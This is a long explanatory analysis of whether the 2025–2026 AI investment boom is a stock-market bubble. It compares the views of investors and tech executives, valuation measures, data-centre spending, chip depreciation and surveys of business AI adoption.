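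Lamont changed his mind mainly because companies had become net sellers of stock, by 3.1% of the market's value according to Acadian Asset Management's *The smart money is selling equity*. Most of that came from SpaceX, which he counted at its full market value when it went public. Without SpaceX, the figure is about 0.25%. He admitted that one company does not amount to a wave of share sales, and that firms might be selling shares to pay for data centres rather than because they think their shares are overpriced.

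His measure is also less exact than it looks. In November 2026 he put net buybacks for the year to November 2025 at $69 billion, or about 0.1% of the market, far below the 0.9% on which he had based his "firm no".

Lamont said a successful listing by the AI developer Anthropic and a wave of hundreds of smaller listings would help make him certain. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, 19 November, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026).

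### A portfolio for investors who are not sure

Inker wrote his November 2025 letter for what he called the "agnostic investor", who suspects a bubble but normally assumes that prices are fair. He argued that such an investor could prepare for a crash without giving up any expected return, by owning cheaper assets instead of large US stocks.

GMO's own version held about 50% in stocks, almost none of it in large US companies, and 20% in US government bonds. Another 28% was in "liquid alternatives", strategies that try to earn more than cash without relying on a rising market, for example by betting that cheap stocks will beat expensive ones. The table compares GMO's forecasts for this portfolio and for the ordinary mix of 60% global shares and 40% US bonds. The dollar amounts show what $100 would become in seven years, which is how long GMO normally assumes prices take to return to fair value.

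| Return after inflation | GMO's portfolio | Ordinary 60/40 mix |
|---|---|---|
| If GMO is right about prices | 6.5% a year ($155) | 0.2% a year ($101) |
| If all assets are fairly priced | 4.5% a year ($136) | 4.5% a year ($136) |

An investor who thinks both cases are equally likely would expect about $146 from GMO's portfolio and $119 from the ordinary mix. She does not need to know whether there is a bubble or when it will burst.

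This was not possible in every bubble. In 2007, GMO expected every risky asset to return less than every safe one, so an investor who feared a crash had to sell most of her shares, and would have earned little if no crash came. At the end of 2021, bonds were overpriced too and cash paid nothing. Inker thought 2025 was more like 2000, when US technology stocks were very expensive but many other assets were cheap.

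The table has no case in which AI succeeds and US stocks return far more than normal, which is what investors worry about most when they sell those stocks. GMO's portfolio would fall behind in that case. The forecasts also assume that some of GMO's own alternative funds, which it earns fees from managing, will beat cash by 4 to 6 percentage points a year. Still, the portfolio gained 17.9% in 2025 up to 12 November, about four points more than the S&P 500.

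Inker and Dalio both want investors to rely less on US stocks, own foreign shares and avoid guessing when a crash will come. But Inker chooses assets because they are cheap, while Dalio mainly wants investments that do not move together. Dalio also recommends gold, which is not among the main holdings Inker lists. Inker included government bonds because they should gain in a recession. Dalio avoided long-term government bonds, and that choice worked out better in 2026.

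### Where Grantham and Dalio part

In January 2026, Grantham thought the bubble was already extreme and had been growing since before ChatGPT, while Dalio wrote that it was in its early stages. But Grantham did not claim that the end was near. He wrote that the usual signs of a peak, such as a collapse in the most speculative stocks while the broad market holds up, were "not yet evident".

Dalio moved closer to Grantham's view during the year. In June, he said his indicator was close to its 1929 and 2000 levels but not at them. In August, a podcast host told him that Grantham saw the biggest investment bubble in American history, and Dalio replied, "He's right."

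They still differ on whether high prices alone are a reason to sell. Dalio says they are not, because he expects prices to hold until investors need cash. Grantham expects a bubble to burst when confidence runs out, which can happen without a shortage of cash. IBTimes UK's *Jeremy Grantham Warns Of Brutal Market Crash* quotes him calling buying and holding "an expensive discipline" in a super bubble. Wallstreetcn's *大空头“火力全开”2.0* reported that in June he advised ordinary investors to stay away from US stocks, especially technology.

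Still, Grantham was not telling people to leave stocks altogether. He had opened a July 2008 letter to investors with "Abandon ship", but he did not repeat that advice in May 2026. He still saw room for gains in emerging markets, where a GMO fund had returned about 70% in twelve months, compared with about 25% for the S&P 500. His advice differs most from Dalio's for someone whose savings are all in an S&P 500 fund. Grantham would have her sell the fund because of its price, while Dalio would have her diversify whether or not there was a bubble.

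## The view that real demand and profits support most of the boom

Grantham and Dalio both expect people who own US stocks today to earn poor returns, but many leaders in technology and finance were more hopeful. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase said that investors had become irrational about parts of the boom, but that AI would be worth the investment overall. Jensen Huang of Nvidia denied there was a bubble, saying that customers wanted more computing power than anyone could supply.

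### Partly irrational, but worth it overall

Pichai gave his view in an interview published on 18 November 2025, two days before Dalio told CNBC markets were in a bubble. According to the BBC's *Google boss warns 'no company is going to be immune'*, he saw "elements of irrationality" in the boom and said the industry can overshoot in investment cycles like this one. He did not name any company or share as overpriced. Asked whether Google would escape if the bubble burst, he said, "I think no company is going to be immune, including us."

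He compared AI with the internet, which had attracted "a lot of excess investment" although nobody now doubts that it was profound. The comparison supports his view of the technology, but it is little comfort to shareholders, because the internet's importance did not protect people who bought technology shares in March 2000, just before the Nasdaq collapsed.

Pichai argued that Alphabet could withstand a bust better than others because it owns the "full stack", from its own AI chips to its models and the data from YouTube. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, said in January that the company spreads the cost of its data centres over advertising, subscriptions and computing power rented to other businesses. If one of these needs less capacity, another may use it. This is a good reason to expect Alphabet to survive a bust, but its shares could still fall sharply, as Amazon's did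 in the dotcom crash. Alphabet's shares had doubled in the seven months before the interview.

Pichai does not appear to have spoken publicly about a bubble in January 2026. On 4 February, Alphabet said it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets that year, up from $91.4 billion in 2025 and $52.5 billion in 2024. *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Pichai expected to be short of computing capacity all year, and that signed orders for Google's cloud services had more than doubled in a year to $240 billion. Alphabet's shares fell more than 6% in late trading, then recovered almost all of the loss. Two weeks later in India, Pichai told reporters that "the investment makes sense" (Fortune, 2026). He did not mention irrationality, though he was defending only his own company's spending.

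Altman had been blunter in August 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Wall Street isn’t worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is*, quotes him as saying that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. He called the valuations of some startups with three employees "insane". In the same conversation, he said OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. He may have believed all this, but small startups also compete with OpenAI for money and staff, so he had little to lose by calling them overpriced.

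A month later he was more relaxed, saying at a data centre under construction in Texas that "there will be booms and busts" over the coming decades, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, however, said that AI would create huge economic value and that "we're also in a bubble", in which many people would lose a lot of money, according to Fortune (2025).

The BBC pointed out how much depends on OpenAI. It put the deals around the company at $1.4 trillion and its 2025 revenue at less than a thousandth of that. OpenAI actually took in about $13 billion that year, or about a hundredth of the deals' value, but its revenue would still have to grow enormously to pay for them.

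Dimon said in October 2025 that some asset prices were "in some form of bubble territory" but that AI "in total" would probably pay off (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Jamie Dimon gets real on AI*). He also put the chance of a stock market correction at 30%. City AM's *JP Morgan warns on AI bubble amid Bank of England caution* reports that he meant within the next six months to two years, and quotes him as saying that "most people involved won't do well".

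His example of a payoff was the internet, which eventually produced Google, YouTube and Meta. But none of these companies was on the stock market in 1999. Google went public in 2004, Facebook (now Meta) started that year, and YouTube started in 2005. The internet paid off "in total" partly for people who invested after the crash, while many who funded the boom lost their money.

Dimon's evidence from his own bank was also weaker than his conclusion. JPMorgan had gained about $2 billion from AI in cost savings and new revenue, and he was confident about specific uses such as detecting fraud. He was less sure about generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, which was receiving most of the money in the boom. Staff said it saved them hours, but he said "We don't really know" what those hours were worth. The models have improved a great deal since then, so his doubt may no longer apply.

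### Huang's test

Huang made the best-known case against a bubble on 21 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in a conversation with Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock. He described AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, followed by chips, cloud services, models and applications. He said the economic benefit comes from the applications, but companies must build the lower layers before it can grow. He estimated that they had spent a few hundred billion dollars so far and would need to spend trillions. He said people see a bubble because the investments are large, and that they are large because all the layers need them.

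As a test, he then pointed to the rental market for Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI). According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said they were very hard to rent and that rental prices were rising even for chips two generations old. If there were too many data centres, owners would be cutting prices to attract customers.

The price of older chips affects whether buyers make money. Suppose a data centre owner pays $30,000 for a GPU and earns $10,000 a year from it after running costs. If better chips make it worthless after three years, the owner only breaks even. If customers will still pay the same rent in the fourth and fifth years, the owner makes $20,000. Rising rents for old chips are therefore good evidence against sceptics' common argument that AI chips lose their value quickly.

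The test is weaker evidence of where the demand comes from. Huang attributed the shortage to established companies, such as the drug maker Eli Lilly, moving research money into computing, and to the creation of more AI startups. Lilly can pay from its profits, but most startups pay with investors' money. If those investors lose confidence, the startups will rent fewer chips and rents will fall. High rents can therefore partly result from the enthusiasm that Huang was using them to justify.

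He also cited venture capital, saying 2025 was its largest year ever, at more than $100 billion worldwide. That is wrong, because investors put more than $600 billion into startups in 2021. Earlier in the conversation, he had more cautiously called 2025 one of the largest years. A record would not have helped his argument much, since startup funding also boomed in 1999 and 2000.

A shortage can also end quickly. Cisco, the network equipment maker, increased its sales by 55% in the year to July 2000 and could not get enough components to fill its orders. Some customers had ordered more than they needed because they expected delays, and after they stopped doing so, Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001. An investor who used Huang's reasoning in the summer of 2000 would have seen strong demand and scarce supply, even though Cisco's shares had peaked in March and begun to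 collapse.

### Wall Street's version

Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment bank Wedbush, told Nolan in August 2025 that the boom was "a 1996 moment with a lot more room to go, not a 1999 moment". He cited the trillions of dollars that companies were spending and expected technology shares to keep rising for at least two to three years, though he conceded that there could be froth among private AI companies. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners advised clients in a note to stay fully invested in US stocks, especially large technology companies, because their earnings were growing and they reinvested their cash well. The S&P 500 rose about 8% between his note and the week of Dalio's January post.

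The comparison with 1996 is less reassuring than Ives suggested. The Nasdaq ended that year at about 1,291. It nearly quadrupled by March 2000, then fell to 1,114 in October 2002, 14% below its 1996 close. An investor who believed Ives would have needed to sell before the gains were lost, and Ives did not say how to tell when to do so.

Wall Street was also divided. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, had argued a month earlier that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued than the market leaders were at the peak of the dotcom boom.

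### What leaders said in January 2026

The Davos meeting began two weeks after Dalio's post, so the remarks made there are a fair sample of what other prominent people thought at the time. Fortune (2026) noted that Altman did not attend. The table compares Dalio's warning with some of the remarks from that week.

| Speaker | Date | View | Stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Dalio, investor | 5 January | AI boom in the early stages of a bubble | Favours gold and foreign shares |
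| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 20 January | A bubble if only technology firms benefit | Sells AI services and owns part of OpenAI |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 21 January | No bubble, since customers cannot get enough chips | Sells the chips |
| Larry Fink, BlackRock | 22 January | No bubble, but "some big failures" | Raises money for AI infrastructure |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Davos week | Parts of the industry probably in a bubble | Runs Alphabet's AI laboratory |
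| Bret Taylor, OpenAI | Davos week | Probably a bubble | Chairs OpenAI and runs an AI startup |
| Andrew Bosworth, Meta | Davos week | Society will not regret the spending, though many companies will fail | Meta is among the largest spenders |
| Abhijit Dubey, NTT Data | Davos week | Construction is outpacing adoption, but any correction will be short | Builds data centres and sells technology services |

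Dimon also spoke at Davos, where he compared AI with the internet and electricity and called its current uses "the tip of the iceberg", according to the World Economic Forum transcript. Neither he nor the moderator brought up a bubble. He remained worried about markets, however, and in May he warned of exuberance, Fortune (2026) reported.

Fink told Bloomberg, "I sincerely believe there is no bubble in the AI space" (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). He had said much the same to CNBC after BlackRock's fourth-quarter results. In that interview, which BlackRock published, the host noted that the firm had raised about $12.5 billion towards a $30 billion goal for infrastructure. In March, Fink predicted "one or two" bankruptcies among big AI companies and said he was comfortable with that (Fortune, 2026).

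In *AI Davos*, Kantrowitz (2026) reports that Hassabis and Taylor both thought a bubble likely, at least in places, even though they lead organisations that would suffer in a bust. Dalio's warning was therefore not unusual that month, even among people who build AI.

Some of the disagreement is over what "bubble" means. Dalio's indicator is based on share prices, buyers and borrowing. Huang would see a bubble if companies were building things that nobody wanted to use. Nadella said that "for this not to be a bubble by definition" the benefits had to spread much more evenly, as quoted in The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026). Fink and Dimon predicted nearly the same future but described it differently. Fink said there was no bubble and expected large failures, while Dimon said that some things were in a bubble and expected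 AI as a whole to pay off.

Surveys can test Nadella's version. *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet is a challenge* (Angelo, 2026) cites a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, in which 56% said their companies had got nothing from AI and only 10% to 12% reported benefits in revenue or costs. In PwC's results, the 12% had gained in both revenue and costs, and roughly another third, which Angelo leaves out, had gained in one of them. So 44% already saw some financial benefit, a much better result for AI than Angelo's summary suggests, although most companies still saw none at the start of 2026.

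Many executives at Davos thought other companies would bear the losses. Axios' *In Davos, the AI bubble is always someone else's problem* (2026) reports that Google pointed to its many businesses, while May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, thought OpenAI and Anthropic were most at risk. Thomas Saueressig of the German software maker SAP, speaking in Munich, said his firm was safe because it left building data centres to its partners. Sridhar Ramaswamy of the data company Snowflake disagreed, and expected a correction to pull down the whole stock market, including his own company.

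### How much the speakers' interests matter

Nearly everyone who denied there was a bubble sold AI or helped to finance it. Huang's company earns more when other companies build more AI infrastructure. Ives has lent his name to an exchange-traded fund that invests in AI companies.

Sellers have a motive to exaggerate, but they also see orders before anyone else does, and their claims may still be true. Outsiders can check Huang's claim about rental prices, which makes it more useful than a general statement of confidence. The sceptics have interests too, since GMO manages funds that avoid large US stocks. People such as Taylor and Hassabis spoke against their own interests, which makes their statements more informative.

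### How sensible companies can build too much together

A company may have good reasons to spend even if the industry as a whole is spending too much. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater for the company than the risk of investing too much, an argument its rivals could also make.

Suppose two companies compete for a market that will produce $100 billion of profit before the cost of data centres. Each can spend $20 billion or $40 billion on data centres. If they spend the same amount, they split the market equally, and if one spends twice as much as the other, it wins three quarters. The table shows what a company has left after paying for them.

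| | Rival spends $20 billion | Rival spends $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends $20 billion | $30 billion | $5 billion |
| Company spends $40 billion | $35 billion | $10 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns $5 billion more by spending $40 billion. The rival reasons the same way, so both spend $40 billion and earn $10 billion each, although each would have earned $30 billion if both had spent less. Neither has made a mistake, but shareholders who expected $30 billion will be disappointed. Customers get twice as much computing capacity.

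Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called the building boom a "tremendous land grab" and said that consumers would benefit from it whatever happened to the companies. "We don't regret railroads," he said. Passengers did benefit from the railways, but British railway shareholders of the 1840s lost about two thirds of their money.

The optimists' best answer is that the market can grow, because more capacity can make AI cheaper and better and so bring in new customers. If the market grows to $160 billion when the two companies each spend $40 billion, each is left with $40 billion, more than either could earn by holding back. Varun Sivaram, whose company Emerald AI helps data centres manage their power use, told Axios that the world had built less than 1% of the computing it would eventually need. But a company that builds ten years too early can still go bankrupt before the demand arrives.

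The evidence in January 2026 was mixed. Alphabet could not keep up with its orders, and older chips were getting more expensive to rent, both signs that demand was growing along with spending. But Dubey, whose company works for both data centre owners and the businesses that are supposed to use AI, saw construction outpacing use. Both can be true for a while if AI developers rent most of the new capacity before ordinary businesses need it.

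### One company's profit is another's cost

Optimists also point out that profits have risen along with share prices, unlike in the dotcom boom, when many internet companies had no profits. The difference is real, but part of the rise in profits comes from spending on AI.

Suppose Nvidia sells a cloud company $100 of chips that cost $40 to make. Nvidia reports a $60 profit immediately. The cloud company expects the chips to last five years, so it records only $20 of the cost each year. In the first year, the two companies together report $40 more profit than they would have without the sale, even if the cloud company has not yet earned anything from the chips. In each of the next four years, they report $20 less. If the cloud company never earns anything from the chips, the two companies' combined loss over the five years is $40, the cost of making them.

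The combined profits of the S&P 500 keep rising as long as chip purchases grow fast enough for the profit on new chips to outweigh the cost of old ones. Those profits would come under pressure if purchases merely stopped growing.

Those who hold this view reply that the largest buyers can afford the chips. Alphabet made a net profit of $132.2 billion in 2025, after deducting that year's share of its data centre costs, and its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that AI spending was "already delivering results across the business". Customers have also committed to pay for $240 billion of cloud orders. However, most of Alphabet's profit still comes from advertising, so its total profit shows that it can pay for the investment but not how much the investment earns. The orders also depend on customers being able to pay, and those customers include Anthropic, which agreed in October 2025 to use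 tens of billions of dollars' worth of Google's chips.

### Where the optimists and Dalio disagree

Dalio shared the optimists' view of the technology and warned only against assuming that the investments would succeed too. Pichai, Altman and Dimon could largely accept that warning, since all three expected some investors to lose money. They were more confident than Dalio that the gains would outweigh the losses, but did not say that people buying shares at current prices would receive those gains.

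Huang, Fink, Ives and Saperstein disagreed with Dalio more seriously, because they saw no need for a general fall in prices. Huang's argument is about whether the world needs more data centres, while Dalio's is about what investors should pay for shares. Every GPU could stay in use for the next ten years and Nvidia's shares could still do badly if investors had already paid for even faster growth.

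Dalio's January estimate of stock returns would prove too low only if the companies behind the boom raised their profits by more than investors already expected. Ives's forecast for technology shares is easier to check because it covers two to three years, ending between August 2027 and August 2028.

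## Whether AI stock prices had run ahead of profits

US stocks were expensive when Dalio wrote his post in January 2026, but company profits grew much faster than share prices over the rest of the year. By early December, the S&P 500 was much cheaper relative to the profits analysts expected, but its price relative to company profits over the past ten years was still close to the record set in 2000. Which comparison is the better guide depends on whether 2026's profits last.

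### Valuations in 2000 and 2026

In January 2026, stock prices were not far below their dotcom level relative to expected profits. The forward P/E divides the price by the profit that analysts forecast for the next twelve months. *Earnings Insight* (2026), a weekly report from the financial data company FactSet, put the market's forward P/E at 22.2 on 9 January, the Friday after Dalio's post. JPMorgan's *Guide to the Markets* puts it at about 25 at the market's peak in March 2000, and FactSet put it at 23.4 that September.

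The S&P 500 closed at 7,297.07 on 4 December 2026 (Yardeni, *US MARKET CALL*, 2026). Analysts expected its companies to earn $427.70 per index share in 2027, according to FactSet data in MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). The index was therefore trading at about 17 times expected 2027 profits.

The cyclically adjusted P/E (CAPE), which is based on the past ten years of profits, barely moved. Grantham and Chancellor gave it as 40 in January, and The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), citing the data site Multpl, gave it as 38.91 on 6 November.

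| Measure for the S&P 500 | March 2000 | January 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| P/E on expected profits | about 25 | 22.2 | about 17 (4 December) |
| CAPE | about 43.5 | 40 | 38.9 (6 November) |
| Expected profits as a multiple of the ten-year average | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 (early November) |
| Expected profits as a share of the price, minus the ten-year bond yield | −2.2 points | +0.3 points | +0.8 points |
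| Share of the index in its ten largest companies | about 27% | about 40% | at least 48% (June) |

Stocks look more expensive by the CAPE, which supports Dalio, than by the forward P/E, which supports his critics, because profits have risen so quickly. Suppose a company earned about $5 a share for ten years and analysts now expect $10. At a price of $170, its forward P/E is 17 and its CAPE is 34. The share is reasonably priced if the company keeps earning $10, but if profits fall back to $5, the buyer has paid 34 times earnings.

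The third row of the table shows how much the whole index depends on such a jump. Dividing the CAPE by the forward P/E cancels out the price and leaves expected profits divided by the ten-year average. Analysts usually leave out one-off costs, so the two ratios count profits slightly differently, and the change in this figure over time matters more than its level. In early November, analysts expected companies to earn 2.2 times their ten-year average, compared with 1.7 times at the dotcom peak.

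Stocks also look better relative to bonds than they did in 2000. At that year's peak, expected profits were about 4% of share prices, while ten-year government bonds yielded more than 6%. By December 2026, expected profits as a share of prices exceeded the bond yield by 0.8 percentage points. That is still a small reward for the extra risk, and the gap was smaller in January, when Dalio estimated that stocks would return slightly less than bonds.

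The latest figure in the last row comes from the "AI Big 10", Bank of America's list of the Magnificent Seven plus the chipmakers Broadcom, AMD and Micron. These ten made up 48% of the index in June, so the ten largest companies must have made up at least that much. A concentrated index is riskier to own, because disappointments at a few companies can pull it down. But concentration is poor evidence of overpricing unless the largest companies' share of the index's value is well above their share of its profits. That was the case for the Magnificent Seven in 2025, which lends some support to Dalio's warning.

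### Profits grew faster than prices

In January, FactSet reported that analysts expected the index's profits to grow 14.9% in 2026, slightly faster than the 12% that Dalio estimated for 2025.

Butters (2026) reported in *“Mag 7” and Other 493 S&P 500 Companies Are Reporting Highest Earnings* that first-quarter profits at the Magnificent Seven beat forecasts by 32.5%. Profits at both the Seven and the other 493 companies grew at their fastest rate since 2021. In October 2025, Butters had reported that analysts expected the S&P 500 to earn $304.88 per share in 2026. By 3 December 2026, the figure was 20% higher, at $367.07, including estimates for the last quarter.

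At 6,966 on 9 January, the index was priced at almost 23 times the year's profits, based on the October forecast. Profits turned out higher than forecast, so the price was in fact 19 times profits, close to the ten-year average for the forward P/E. Investors in 2000 were instead surprised by weaker profits, which fell by about 30% the next year.

Forecasts of S&P 500 companies' profits over the following twelve months rose by 34% between the start of 2026 and 5 November, while share prices rose by 7%, according to a post by the investment writer Charlie Bilello cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7, Below Its 10-Year Average* (2026). Prices rise faster than profits in a typical bubble, so the faster growth in profit forecasts is the best evidence against Dalio's warning.

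The growth also spread beyond the technology giants. The table starts with Dalio's estimates for 2025 and forecasts FactSet reported early in 2026. The later figures, also from FactSet, appear in *从Mag7到Lag7！四年来首次，科技七巨头盈利增速不及标普493* (樊, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

| Profit growth from a year earlier | Magnificent Seven | Other 493 companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (Dalio's estimate) | 22% | 9% |
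| 2026 (forecast early in the year) | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 (nearly all results in) | 27.0% | 34.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | 24.1% | 30.8% |

The third quarter was the first since late 2022 in which profits at the other 493 companies grew faster. But the 493 include Micron, whose memory chips go into AI data centres, so this does not necessarily mean that the market depends less on a handful of AI companies. In October, leaving out just Micron and Nvidia reduced the estimate of profit growth for the whole index from 29% to 20%, according to Nordqvist's *Why strong headline earnings growth needs a closer look* (2026). Even 20% is rapid growth, so AI chips explain a large part of the boom in profits but not all of it.

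One-off items also distort the comparison. Laidley's *Third-Quarter Earnings Are Going Well—Unless You're Big Tech* (2026) notes that a fall of nearly $9 billion in the value of Alphabet's shareholdings and a $10 billion legal charge at Meta held back the Magnificent Seven's earnings growth. Growth at the other companies looked better than it was because Boeing and the telecoms company EchoStar had taken heavy charges a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *These surprising stocks could be some of the biggest drivers* (2026).

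On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice the $57 billion of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56 cents of every dollar of sales. At its share price at the end of September, about $227, Nvidia was valued at roughly 21 times that quarter's annualized profit. Cisco, with which Dalio compared it in 2024, had reached 100 times expected profits. Nvidia's shares would look expensive only if its profits were about to shrink. They could, because a profit margin that high attracts competitors and gives customers a reason to design their own chips.

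### Why a lower P/E may be a warning

The S&P 500 fell from a record 7,818 on 6 October (Ro, 2026, *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market*) to 6,910 on 20 November, then recovered part of the loss. Analysts were raising their profit forecasts as the sell-off began, so the forward P/E fell partly because investors trusted those forecasts less.

Investors may be right to doubt analysts' profit forecasts. Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKETS CALL*, points out that the forward P/E tends to fall before a recession, because investors see trouble coming before analysts cut their forecasts. He does not expect a recession this time and calls the fall a buying opportunity. He also notes that shares in the average company had not gone through a correction.

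Ordinary over-optimism in analysts' forecasts would raise the P/E only slightly. Over the past 25 years, forecasts made at the start of a year have been 5.9% too high on average, according to MarketWatch. If the forecast for 2027 is too high by the same amount, companies would earn about $404 per index share and the P/E would be 18 instead of 17. For the 4 December price to match January's 22.2 times profits, 2027 earnings would have to be about $329 per index share, 10% less than in 2026. Earnings have fallen further than that before, but such a fall would take a recession or a sharp drop in AI spending.

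Profit margins are another reason for caution. FactSet reported that third-quarter margins were the second highest in more than 15 years. Grantham objects that investors pay high prices for unusually high profits. By December, investors were no longer paying an unusually high multiple of expected profits, but those profits were further above normal than earlier in the year.

### Spending, cash and AI revenue

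Much of the growth in profits came from the data centre boom. Whether that growth can continue depends on what customers spend and what they earn from that spending.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These figures add up to $740 billion because Alphabet's and Meta's are upper limits. The four companies spent about $209 billion in the third quarter, according to an estimate cited by 樊.

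This is more than some of them can pay for out of current income. Alphabet's free cash flow (the cash its operations bring in minus its capital spending) was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter, the first negative figure since the company went public in 2004. It fell further in the third quarter, and Meta's has turned negative too. Both companies still report large profits, and Alphabet could restore its free cash flow by building less. But for now, they have to draw on savings or borrow to keep building at this pace.

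Laidley reports that cloud revenue growth sped up at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon in the third quarter, as analysts had hoped. But the companies' older businesses disappointed investors. Alphabet's shares had their worst day on record after its search revenue grew 12%, compared with a forecast of nearly 15%. The shortfall matters for the AI boom because search advertising pays for much of what Alphabet is building.

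AI developers' revenue is much smaller than the spending on data centres. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and said at the end of March 2026 that its revenue was $2 billion a month. In April, Anthropic said its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Such "run rates" multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve, so they overstate what a company has taken in so far and will overstate the year's revenue if customers leave. Still, Anthropic's run rate had more than tripled in a few months, so any comparison based on 2025 revenue is badly out of date.

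Dalio's case is stronger for private companies like OpenAI than for Nvidia or Alphabet, because OpenAI's investors were paying for profits that did not exist yet. Grantham and Chancellor cited OpenAI's own forecasts of a $17 billion loss in 2026 and a $35 billion loss in 2027, along with a reported valuation of $750 billion, nearly 58 times its 2025 revenue.

Some of the revenue also circulates between AI companies and their investors. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which uses Amazon as its main cloud provider. When Anthropic spends investors' money on computing, Amazon records revenue even though no outside customer has paid for anything. If a business pays Anthropic $1 and Anthropic passes it on to Amazon, the two companies record $2 of revenue in total, but only $1 of it is evidence that a customer values the product.

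### How chip lifetimes affect profit

A company depreciates its chips by spreading their cost over the years it expects to use them. It chooses the number of years, within limits its auditors accept.

Suppose a company's $100 billion of chips bring in $30 billion a year after electricity and other running costs. If the company spreads the cost of the chips over six years, it deducts $16.7 billion a year and reports an annual profit of $13.3 billion. Spreading the same cost over three years would raise the deduction to $33.3 billion a year and turn the profit into a loss of $3.3 billion.

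A long depreciation schedule only delays the cost. If better chips make these worthless after three years, a company on the six-year schedule must deduct the remaining $50 billion all at once.

Grantham and Chancellor complain that the largest chip buyers have lengthened their depreciation schedules just as spending took off. Between 2020 and 2025, Meta extended its schedule from 3 years to 5.5, and Google and Microsoft extended theirs from 3 years to 6. Grantham and Chancellor expect progress in chip design to shorten the chips' useful lives. Amazon moved in the direction they recommend in 2025 by cutting the assumed life of some of its servers from 6 years to 5, citing the pace of AI development.

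The rising rents for older chips that Huang described support the longer schedules, but only while chips are scarce. When capacity is plentiful, customers can insist on the newest chips, which do more work for each unit of electricity, and rent from the old ones may no longer cover the cost of powering them.

### The revenue that one year's spending requires

To estimate how much the four companies would have to sell to make their 2026 spending worthwhile, we can assume that all $725 billion goes on AI, that everything they buy lasts six years and is then worthless, and that they want to earn 10% a year on the money. We can also assume that electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue, that sales begin immediately, and that there are no taxes.

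If the $725 billion is treated as a loan repaid in six equal yearly instalments at 10% interest, the repayments come to about $166 billion a year. Only 60 cents of each dollar of revenue is left after running costs, so the companies need about $277 billion of extra revenue ($166 billion ÷ 0.6) every year for six years.

If the lifetime is three years instead of six and nothing else changes, the yearly instalment rises to about $292 billion and the revenue needed rises 75%, to about $486 billion.

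| Assumed life of the equipment | Needed each year after running costs | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $166 billion | $277 billion |
| Three years | $292 billion | $486 billion |

The four companies' combined revenue, from all their businesses, grew by about $210 billion in 2025. Even with the longer lifetime, they would need a larger increase than that to justify a single year's spending. If they spend as much again in 2027, they will need another $277 billion a year.

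The example is too harsh because part of the money goes on buildings and power connections that last for decades, and some of Amazon's goes on warehouses. But it also leaves out taxes and the time new data centres take to fill, which makes it too generous.

The revenue run rates that OpenAI and Anthropic gave in the spring total about $54 billion a year, a fifth of the lower requirement. The two companies do not have to supply all of the required revenue, because Meta also earns money from AI by choosing advertisements better, and Google by improving search. Neither Meta nor Google reports that revenue separately, so it is hard for outsiders or the companies to show whether the spending is paying off.

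Even if AI revenue covers the cost of the data centres, it may not raise the total profits of the S&P 500, because some of it will come at the expense of other companies in the index. Shares in Adobe, which makes design software, had fallen 38% in 2026 by early December, and MarketWatch reports that investors worry AI tools will reduce the need for products like Adobe's.

### What adoption studies can show

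The spending can pay off only if customers keep finding AI worth buying. Studies of how businesses use AI can help show whether they do, but not whether a share price is right, since that also depends on who keeps the gains and how much growth investors have already paid for.

The most quoted figure, that 95% of company AI pilots brought no return, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly described AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at four industry conferences. They counted a tool as a success if the company used it beyond the pilot stage and could measure its effect, and they looked at returns six months after the pilot.

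The 95% figure is misleading as a failure rate because it includes organisations that never ran a pilot. The report found that 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a specific business task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into full use. The failure rate among those that ran a pilot was therefore 75%. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had put them into use, though the researchers thought these chatbots mainly helped individual workers and did little for company profits.

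The study has other weaknesses. People who attend a conference and agree to fill in a survey are not typical of all managers, and 52 organisations are too few for a precise percentage. Six months is a short time to change how a company works. Many companies never tried to calculate a benefit, so the lack of a measured benefit does not show that there was none. NANDA develops technology for AI agents, and the report recommended such systems. Its research dates from the first half of 2025, when models could do much less on their own.

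Other surveys gave very different answers. In October 2025, the Wharton School found that about three quarters of the roughly 800 business leaders it surveyed already saw a positive return on generative AI. In PwC's survey of chief executives, 44% reported some financial benefit. The results differ partly because saying a tool was worth its price is a much weaker claim than showing its effect in the accounts.

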